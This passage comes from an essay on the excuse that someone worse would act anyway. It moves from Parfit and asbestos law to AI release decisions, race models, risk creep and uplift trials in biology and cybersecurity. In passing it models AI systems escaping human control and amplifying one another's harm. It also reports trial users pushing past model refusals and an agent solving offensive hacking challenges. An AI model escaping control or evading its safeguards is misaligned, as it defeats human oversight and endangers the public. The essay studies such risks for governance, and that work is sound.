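George's rival does nothing if George takes the job. In other cases both people act, and either act alone would have caused the harm. Philosophers call such harm overdetermined. In the simplest case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and each shot alone would have killed him. X and Y can each truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit holds that an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. By that standard neither gunman harmed the victim, which seems absurd.

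Parfit's solution was to judge what the two gunmen did together. An act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The set includes the acts of the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. That group includes both gunmen but not a bystander, because the man would have lived if just the two gunmen had held their fire.

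The test gives different results in two further cases. In the first, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Y would have killed the man whatever X did. If only one of them had acted differently, the man would still have died, so both belong to the group and both act wrongly. In the second, Y also kills the poisoned man, but only as a side effect of saving somebody else's life, and only because the man is already doomed. Without the poison, Y would have left him alone, so X could have prevented the death without Y's help, and Parfit holds X alone responsible.

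Parfit himself noticed a difficulty with the proposal. Suppose five people stand on a platform to raise a lift and rescue a hundred trapped miners, when four would have been enough. The rescue would have failed only if at least two of them had stayed away. Any two of the five therefore count as a smallest group, so the test does not pick out one group that saved the miners. Parfit withdrew the whole idea in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that the group could include only people whose own acts had real effects, however small. That brings back the question about single acts that the group was supposed to replace.

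Parfit instead judged each gunman by what he had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was ending a life, and each acted wrongly. If they had agreed to shoot together, each did wrong earlier, by making it likely that the other would fire. And if there was any chance that the other would hold his fire, then not shooting could save the man and could not make things worse. The only gunman these arguments don't cover is one who is certain that the other will fire and has no agreement with him, and Parfit thinks his blame depends on why he fired. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a book chapter that also rejects the group view, gives motives a larger role, suggesting that the agents' intentions help determine whether the act is permissible, not just how much blame they deserve.

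Cases like the certain gunman are rare outside philosophy, because people who say that others will go ahead anyway can seldom be sure of it. Whether other people's choices can be treated as fixed may also depend on who is asking. Parfit discusses an example from Donald Regan in which two people must each choose A or B. The best result comes if both choose B, the second best if both choose A, and a bad one if their choices differ. If both choose A, each can correctly say that switching alone would have made things worse. Parfit replies that other people's choices are part of the circumstances when one person asks what to do, but not when they ask what they should do together. Two rivals can therefore each have a valid excuse even though they could have reached a better outcome together.

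### Asbestos and the but-for test

Courts have a similar problem, because they normally decide whether a defendant caused an injury by asking whether it would have happened "but for" the defendant's breach of duty. Under this test, neither of the two gunmen counts as a cause. Parfit quotes the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote that in cases like this the test "must break down altogether" unless courts also recognise causes that were sufficient without being necessary.

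The best-known English example involves mesothelioma, a fatal cancer nearly always caused by breathing in asbestos. *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002) concerned workers whom more than one employer had exposed to the dust. The disease was as likely to have started from a single fibre as from many, and nobody could show whose fibres were responsible. One employer's dust may have been the only cause, so this is not quite overdetermination. The but-for test still gave the same result as with the gunmen, because each careless employer could blame the others and the worker could recover nothing. The House of Lords allowed the claims, holding that it was enough that an employer had materially increased the risk.

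The Lords kept this exception narrow. According to *House of Lords asbestos judgment marks significant development in the law*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, they set six conditions and stressed the special facts of the case. Every employer must have had a duty to protect the worker from the dust and breached it, and the worker must be unable to prove which breach caused the disease because of the limits of medical science. The Lords accepted that it was rough justice to make a company pay for a death it may not have caused, but thought the alternative more unjust.

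They also had to decide how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords made each one liable only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months. A victim can now recover the full amount from any one of the employers, which must then pursue the others for their shares. The UK Supreme Court has since described the arrangement as a special rule prompted by the unusual features of the disease.

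The rule also has limited bearing on the moral question, because it determines who pays after people have broken their duties, not whether anyone may create the risk in the first place. The courts decide that separately, by asking whether the employer took reasonable care. An employer could not have defended its dusty workshop by showing that the worker's next job would be just as dusty.

### What would happen and what ought to happen

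The baseline for George's decision is a prediction about the other chemist. But the choice of a baseline can be a moral judgment, as Robert Nozick showed in a 1969 essay on coercion. Roughly, a threat would leave people worse off than they would otherwise be, and an offer would leave them better off. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and then proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the owner has no right to beat the slave or to own him. Nozick proposed using whichever of these two courses of events the recipient would prefer, which here is the moral one.

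Neither baseline is easy to apply. What normally happens can change without anyone being coerced. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives his example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. A moral baseline avoids this problem but requires people to agree about what they owe one another, which is often what they are arguing about.

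Alan Wertheimer raised a similar question about deals that benefit both sides in his 1996 book *Exploitation*. Suppose a tow-truck driver finds a motorist stranded in a blizzard and charges $500 for a job that would normally cost $100. The motorist is far better off than if the driver had never come along. Wertheimer would compare the price with the one a competitive market would produce, and by that standard the driver has taken $400 too much. But if the driver was free to drive past, it seems odd to call the rescue worse, since the motorist would much rather be rescued. One reply is that people may be free to stay out of a transaction and still owe the other side fair terms if they enter it. Because the motorist ended up better off, the driver did no harm, but may still have taken unfair advantage.

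George reduces the danger if the baseline is the other chemist in the post, but contributes to it if the baseline is a world where nobody develops these weapons. George can fairly use the first baseline because he does not control whether the research goes ahead. The laboratory does control that, so it cannot defend its programme by saying that the less zealous of two candidates is running it.

### Counting on one's own misconduct

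A prediction can also include the agent's own future behaviour. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed this in 1986 using the case of Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. The professor is the best person for the job and could easily do it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review. Say the result is worth 10 if he accepts and writes it, 6 if he declines and someone else writes it, and 0 if he accepts and writes nothing.

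Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, compare what would actually follow from each answer. Accepting would lead to an outcome worth 0 and declining to one worth 6, so the professor ought to decline. Possibilists conclude that he ought to accept, because the best course open to him is to accept and then write. Actualism has the awkward consequence that a vice can reduce a person's obligations, so that the lazier the professor is, the less he has to do. Possibilism, also awkwardly, tells him to accept even though he can foresee that this will lead to the worst result. Jackson and Pargetter reply to the objection about vice that the professor is still at fault, because he ought to accept *and* write the review, and he won't.

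The dispute matters when someone cites their own bad conduct as a reason for leniency. Suppose a factory owner asks an inspector for a permit to discharge some waste into the river, and says that without it the night shift will secretly dump twice as much. An inspector who can't police the river at night might reasonably grant the permit. The owner can't use the same prediction as a justification, because the owner runs the night shift and could order it not to dump.

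Some philosophers take the middle position that future misconduct counts as fixed only if nothing the agent could decide now would prevent it. That seems right for the factory. It also makes the excuse harder for organisations to use than for individuals. The professor may be unable to control what he will feel like doing next month, but a company can often bind itself by signing a contract or giving an outsider control of the decision.

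### When the excuse works

"Someone worse would do it" can justify an act when it is true, when the act keeps the worse person out, and when no better option is available. The justification is stronger if the agent would stop once the other person was no longer a danger, like the man in Parfit's example who kills only because the poison has made the death inevitable. When the stakes are as high and immediate as Jim's, even Williams leans towards accepting the argument. Cases like George's remain disputed, but Williams's objection supports only people who want to refuse, not a chemist who is eager for the job and mentions the zealous rival afterwards.

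The excuse only lessens blame when the agent believed it for good reasons and was wrong. If a trusted colleague had invented the zealous rival, George's work would have made the world more dangerous, but nobody could fairly condemn him for it. He would deserve more blame if he had wanted to believe the story and never checked it, or if he had heard it from someone who stood to gain if he took the job. Pressure can also make a wrong choice easier to forgive, as when a parent takes the job because the family has no other income.

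The excuse that someone else would do it anyway fails when the worse actor is the agent's own future self or staff, since the agent could restrain them. It also fails when members of a group each use the others as the excuse, as two gunmen would if they had agreed to shoot, or when the agent would have done the same thing without a rival. If the replacement would be exactly as harmful, the excuse shows at most that the act did no additional harm. The agent still needs some other reason to do it, such as a salary.

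## Models of how several developers' choices add up

A developer that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has none assumes that the total risk will stay about the same, which is sometimes true. Suppose anyone can download an AI model that explains how to make a certain toxin, and a second company is deciding whether to filter the same explanation out of its own product. If everyone who might misuse the explanation knows about the first model and can use it just as easily, the filter protects nobody. It still costs money, and it will sometimes turn away a toxicologist with a legitimate question.

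Marginal analysis is useful because it can identify safeguards that make the world no safer. Williams and colleagues object to using competitors as a baseline, but they think measuring marginal risk is sensible in general, and they understand why a company would not want to pay for such safeguards. Marginal analysis can also help direct limited testing effort. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends intensive evaluation, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and simpler checks for models well behind them. It adds that a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm the model could do later.

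### Checking that the total stays the same

According to Williams and colleagues, before a company relaxes a safeguard on these grounds, it has to establish that a rival's model has reached the dangerous level of capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguard would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

A company can easily overrate a rival's model, since its only evidence may be the rival's own announcements. Even a company's own model can be hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. A company can also underrate a rival's safeguards, because rivals keep some of them confidential and may get the same protection from a different technique. Both mistakes make relaxing safeguards look safer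 than it is, and commercial pressure makes both more likely.

Whether the total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues give three conditions:

- Malicious users know about the riskier model.
- They can switch to it with little trouble.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A would-be attacker may use the best-known product, or may lack the hardware and skill to run an open-weight model. Someone who has both models can use each for what it does best, perhaps planning an attack with one and writing the code with the other. These judgments are not based on measurements. The first two conditions probably fail mostly for casual or impulsive users, but the third can fail for experts too.

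Accidents are different because they happen without anyone seeking them out. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous health advice to one in a million users each year. With 100 million users, it harms 100 people a year. If a second company launches a chatbot with the same error rate and attracts 50 million people who hadn't used the first, it harms 50 more, even though it has no new capabilities. The total would stay the same only if the second company took all its users from the first.

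Failures that do not depend on users at all can accumulate as well. If each of two systems has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

If ten systems each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 9.6%. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Two companies that train their models in the same flawed way may well fail together, and the chance of at least one escape would then stay closer to 1%. But Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped systems could exchange code or amplify one another's harmful behaviour, which would make two escapes worse than the sum of their separate effects.

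### How two developers can each cite the other

Suppose two companies have similar systems, and the yearly risk of some harm is 1% if neither system is released, 4% if only one is and 5% if both are. Once both are released, each company can correctly say that its own system adds only 1 point, because the risk would be 4% without it. Those two figures add up to 2 points, but the two releases together raised the risk by 4.

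The gap arises because each system partly substitutes for the other. If they were perfect substitutes, the risk would be 4% with one or both, and each company could truthfully say that its own release added nothing, even though together they had quadrupled the risk. This has the same structure as Parfit's case of the two gunmen. One way to divide the 4 points in the original example is to average each company's contribution over the two possible release orders. The first company to release adds 3 points and the second adds 1, so each averages 2. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It accounts for the whole increase, but it doesn't measure how much a company's own decision would change the risk.

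With the same numbers, what each company expects of the other can determine whether both release. Suppose neither has released anything yet, and each thinks the benefits of its release would justify at most 2 extra points of risk. A company will hold back if it expects the other to hold back, because releasing would add 3 points, but it will release if it expects the other to release, because its own release would then add only 1. The total risk could therefore be 1% or 5%, even with the same values and technology.

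### Risk creep

A moving baseline can similarly hide an increase over time. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 5% of its previous level, the total rises by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), so a yearly risk of 4% would become 6.5%. If the developers had all used the original 4% as the baseline and allowed an increase of at most a fifth, the fourth release would have exceeded the limit. Successive drug trials can drift in a similar way.

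This is the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. A fixed-date baseline would prevent it, but the Forum doubts that developers could keep to one without industry-wide or international rules. If the baseline moves, one irresponsible company can also shift it for everyone at once by releasing something dangerous. Williams and colleagues call this sudden shift a race to the bottom and compare the gradual one to a frog in slowly heating water.

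The Forum suggests, as one approach, that developers commit to safety standards as strict as the current norm and share enough information about their safeguards to make that possible. This would stop a company from falling behind the others, but it would not stop them all from lowering their standards together. Combining a fixed baseline with one that moves with competitors' behavior doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. The Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model was before safeguards, but allowed itself to consider competitors when choosing the safeguards. Under such an arrangement, a company can identify a danger using the fixed baseline and then do less about it because of what its competitors do.

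### When developers race

The calculations so far treat each system's risk as given, but developers in a race may accept more risk to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the team's chosen safety level; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

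A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if it wins, which it does one time in *n*. The gain and the cost balance when

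*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas with *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger here because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that learns it is weak can compensate by skimping on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to do the same to stay ahead. Adding teams also increases the danger, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *µ* at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster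 from 1.3% to 0.5%.

This exception gives a careful developer little support for joining the race. The argument for release relies on some developers caring more about disasters than others, but the teams in the model differ only in skill. The argument also relies on the winner completely displacing its rivals, which the model assumes by letting only the winner cause a disaster. The model does explain why competitors cut corners.

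The result about information is also less general than it looks. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that the team with the highest score usually, but not always, wins. When capabilities are revealed, competitors who find that they are far apart compete less, while those who find that they are close cut safety drastically. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge unless a small lead makes victory nearly certain. Publishing the results of capability tests could therefore calm a race or intensify it, depending on how decisive a small lead is.

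### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers with no wish to win can release too much between them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some action alone. Each estimates the value of the action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group. If the action is in fact harmful and each of *N* members has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one acts is

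1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If five developers each have a 20% chance of error and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them errs is about 67%. It would be closer to 20% if they all relied on the same evidence and made the same mistakes.

The 67% chance that at least one of the five developers releases includes each developer's own 20% chance of error, so a developer can't cite it as proof that somebody else will release anyway. If one developer rules out releasing, the chance that at least one of the other four goes ahead is 59%, so its restraint makes some difference. But if all five treat that 59% as a reason to release first, release becomes certain.

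Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence, or each can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged against it. In one of their examples, the true value and the errors both typically vary by about 1 unit. A member of a pair should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1. The same reasoning applies in reverse when any one member can spoil a joint project, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify. A developer that breaks a shared pause because it alone thinks the pause is a mistake would be a unilateralist of this kind.

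The model assumes that the value of the action doesn't depend on who takes it. A developer that claims to be safer than its rivals denies this, so the curse does not directly refute its claim. But its belief that it is safer is still an estimate, and several competitors may believe the same about themselves. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, raises a different doubt by pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle.

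### When a careful developer lowers the total

Some later models include developers who differ in how seriously they take safety. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, competitors buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and a government decides whose computing to subsidise. A developer counts as safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive and so requires more investment. Subsidising the more safety-conscious developer is better than subsidising its rival if the difference between them is large and only the winner can cause a disaster. If every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the more safety-conscious one is not reliably better, even when the difference is large.

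Helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival is often worse than giving no help. The help can put the rival further behind, and the rival may cut safety to keep up. A large enough subsidy avoids this, because the rival can then barely compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues checked these results at many combinations of inputs instead of proving them, and some of the results change if carefulness is defined differently. If the more careful developer is defined as the one that expects a disaster to be worse, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one.

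The two assumptions about who can cause a disaster correspond to complete displacement and no displacement. Which is more realistic depends on the threat. Every company in the market can give bad medical advice, but if the first system of some kind would gain decisive power, the companies that lose the race might never get to build theirs. The results are least reassuring for a company that is a little more careful than its rivals and a little ahead of or behind them, which is probably how many frontier developers would describe themselves.

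*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that entry by a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances, as can consolidation or commitment devices. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and adding firms shifts the industry towards speed. Past a certain number, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. The benefit of entry therefore depends on the entrant behaving differently from the firms already racing, and an ordinary company would face the same incentives as they do.

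*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which one lab holding back alone reduces risk, though not by much. Three equally careful labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When all three race, each spends 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops, the others slow to 35% and the chance falls to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same very slow pace would lower it to 6%, so the single lab achieves only 27% of that reduction. Whether rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint depends on how large the prize for winning is compared with what every surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins.

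This counts against the fear that one lab pausing alone would leave the world less safe, but not conclusively, because Gan's model assumes that all labs are equally careful. It therefore cannot show what happens when the safest lab pauses.

### What the models need to have measured

Gan acknowledges that these percentages depend on assumptions. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the figure for a full-speed race is 25% instead, the gap between racing and a common slow pace shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Racing is still worse, so that conclusion depends less on the assumptions than the exact percentages do. Other inputs also matter a great deal. For example, nobody has measured the value of an early lead, and halving it in the model lowers the risk from racing from 75% to 49%.

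The difficulty is worse for the claim that release is safer, because changing the inputs can reverse the answer, not just change its size. The careful developer in Jensen and colleagues' model helps under one assumption but may do harm under another. A company that picks its assumptions after deciding to release can probably find a model that supports its decision.

Researchers have begun to measure some of the inputs to these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a racing game of at least five rounds, choosing between safe and unsafe development. Players' unsafe choices depended on their early habits, their opponent's behaviour and their fear of falling behind, and could not be explained by their taste for risk alone. This supports the idea that a trailing rival cuts corners. But unsafe choices in the game put only the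 player's own progress at risk, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave when a failure would harm everyone.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) starts from the capabilities of five real AI models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. It compares releasing each new model to everyone with giving it to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind. The outcome depended on the capability gap between attackers and defenders rather than on how capable the newest model was. Who gets access first is therefore a separate decision from whether to release. A company claiming that its release displaces a rival's would also need to know how many attackers, and how many ordinary users, would go to the rival if the company held back.

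## Controlled trials of what AI adds to a user's abilities

One input to these models is how much an AI system improves what a person can do, and researchers have measured it fairly directly. Their main tool is the uplift trial, which resembles a drug trial. They randomly assign participants to attempt a task with or without an AI system, then compare the two groups' results. The group without the system is the baseline. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI system.

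Without random assignment, a difference in performance between people who use AI and people who don't could come from who chose to use it. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a contest in which 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. The teams chose whether to enter with AI, and those that knew how to set up an agent may also have been better hackers.

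Researchers can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio. If 10% of the comparison group and 30% of the AI group succeed, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a ratio of 3. If only 5% of the comparison group had succeeded, the difference would rise to 25 points, but the ratio would double to 6.

### How the comparison group changes the result

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic calls the trial controlled but does not say whether it assigned people at random. The comparison group, which had basic internet resources, averaged 25% (±13 points). The group that also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63% (±13 points), for a reported ratio of 2.53.

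Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 came in below 2.8, but close enough that the company could not rule out the need for stricter protections. This judgment depended heavily on the internet group's score. If that group had scored 22%, well within the stated margin, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have put the ratio above 2.8. Because the internet group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4, so no model could have reached 5 in this trial.

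Another group used Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, and scored 42%. Compared with that group, Opus 4 added 21 points instead of 38, and the ratio fell to 1.5. A group using a rival's model as good as Opus 4 would have scored about 63%, and Opus 4 would have seemed to add nothing. A group with neither AI nor the internet would presumably have scored below 25%, which would have made Opus 4 look more dangerous even though the model and its users were the same.

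Anthropic says it used the internet as the comparison because it was the "most easily accessible alternative". That made sense when chatbots were new, but many people can now open a free chatbot as easily as a search engine. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Several said that AI joins many existing tools rather than replacing a single one, so the result always depends on which tools the comparison group has. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

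Anthropic has also compared a new model with an older one. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of its 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, against 6.6 for those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison comes closer to measuring what a release adds for existing customers.

Even an "internet only" group is now hard to define, because many search engines show an AI-written answer above the ordinary results. Researchers can try to block these answers, but some participants may still see them or secretly open a chatbot. If a quarter of Anthropic's internet group had secretly used Opus 4 and benefited fully, the group's average would have risen from 25% to about 35%, and the ratio between the AI and internet groups' averages would have dropped from 2.5 to 1.8.

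Blocking all AI for the comparison group creates a different problem, because fewer and fewer people use the internet without it. The trial then measures what AI adds to a search engine of several years ago, which is useful for judging AI as a whole but less useful for judging one additional model.

### Biology and cyber trials of 2025 and 2026

Early in 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each published a biology study based on written plans or answers, and neither found that AI had a statistically significant effect. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a trial of this kind, apparently not counting OpenAI's earlier study.

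Three larger studies followed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems they solved on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), done for the UK AI Security Institute, tested people of different skill levels on hacking challenges.

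| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Main result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8–10 per group | Basic internet | Average score of 63% with Opus 4, 25% without | ±13 points for each group |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Internet, with AI search answers avoided | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 95% interval: 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Internet, with AI blocked | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | 95% interval for the ratio: 0.24 to 2.62 |
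| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | No AI | On the easiest challenge, 18 points of uplift for novices and 5 for technical participants | Uplift generally not statistically significant |

The laboratory trial is the hardest to dismiss as unrealistic. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble a demanding virology procedure, and the main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks. Both groups could use ordinary websites. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Network and device firewalls blocked AI tools, including AI search answers, for the internet-only group. Four of that group's 76 members later reported occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

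Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. This doesn't show that AI gave no help, because with so few successes the interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

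Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group. The difference was clearer among people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%, with a p-value of 0.025). But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they chose afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

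This result differs greatly from the fourfold improvement in the computer-based study, probably in part because the tasks were different. A chatbot can answer a virology question directly, but it can't do physical lab work, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The designs also differ. In the computer-based study, ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with and without AI by a fixed rule instead of at random. The researchers told participants in the comparison condition how to avoid AI search answers and tracked AI use on the study's own platform, but could not rule out use elsewhere.

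How much a model adds also depends on how well people use it. In the computer-based study, models working alone often beat the novices they were supposed to help, and in the laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker with more practice might get more out of the same model. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies often conflate how well people use AI now with how well they will use it a few years after a release. Trials mostly measure current use, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people will use it later.

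The models in the cyber trial kept their safeguards. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore partly measured how well the safeguards worked, whereas the laboratory trial was closer to measuring what the models could do without them. A company comparing itself with a careless rival should test with the safeguards on, since they are supposed to be what makes it safer. Testers should remove them to learn what a thief could do with a stolen model.

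The cyber result also went out of date within months. Participants worked between September 2025 and January 2026, and almost none completed the harder challenges, with or without AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a programming agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour with simple instructions, for less than $20 in total. The retest had no comparison group of people, but one was hardly necessary, since people with 2025 chatbots had nearly always failed the harder challenges in eight hours.

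New models will keep coming out while slow trials are running. METR (2026), in a post by someone who worked on the laboratory trial, notes that four new frontier models launched during it. The AI group could use two of them before the trial ended, so the trial did not test a fixed set of tools. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each model. This plan relies on companies being able to tighten safeguards after a bad result, which they can do with a closed model but not with one that people have already downloaded.

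Published trials may not be typical either. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and three of these will probably never be published because of commercial or security concerns. Some published trials omit basic details, such as how long participants had for the task.

### Comparing with a past date

OpenAI and Anthropic both use fixed-date baselines in their thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's biological capability as "High" if, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI also tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the outcome at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI uses its researchers' productivity in 2024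 as the baseline.

Anthropic's 2023 baseline applies to its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model meets that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and GPT-4 in early 2023, so OpenAI's 2021 baseline counts all the help that chatbots give, while Anthropic's counts only help beyond what GPT-4 made available. The two thresholds concern different users and different weapons, however, so neither is simply stricter.

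Measuring against a baseline from a fixed date prevents risk from creeping up unnoticed. Suppose a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task is 2% with the tools of 2021, 8% with the models anyone can use today, and 9% with a new model. The new model adds 7 percentage points over the 2021 baseline but only 1 over today's.

Anthropic had no human baseline for one set of biology questions it used to test Opus 4, so it used a moving baseline and compared the score with that of its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Anthropic treated this as only weak evidence of safety because of the danger of risk creep.

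But a comparison with a fixed date doesn't show how much the latest release changed. In the example, 6 of the 7 points come from models that are already available, so a company that withheld its new model would prevent at most 1. A reader who sees only the 7 points might blame the newest model for the whole increase. The figure could also rise without any new model, as people get better at using the old ones.

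Researchers also have difficulty reproducing the conditions of a fixed date in a trial. They can block chatbots, but they can't restore the web of 2021 or make participants forget what they have learned from AI since then. As time passes, a comparison with 2021 relies more on estimates of what people could do then and less on measurement.

### From ability to risk

Even a perfect measurement of ability would not give the change in risk, because risk also depends on how many people try to cause harm and how much damage they do. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has tried to include these factors. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the yearly harm from a type of attack into four parts:

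yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimate each part for attackers who use little or no AI. They then ask experts how each part would change if attackers had a model with a given score on a standard test. The experts give ranges, and a computer draws from them many times to produce a spread of possible totals. The added risk is the difference between the totals with and without the model.

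Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. The baseline harm is then $20 million a year. If AI raised the chance of success to 3% and changed nothing else, the harm would be $30 million. If it also raised the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, and the damage per success by 10%, the harm would be about $47.5 million. An uplift trial that measured only the chance of success would miss more than half of the increase.

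*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its baseline comes from threat reports, past cases and an expert's review. It estimates that the AI systems of the time raised the total risk in seven of the nine.

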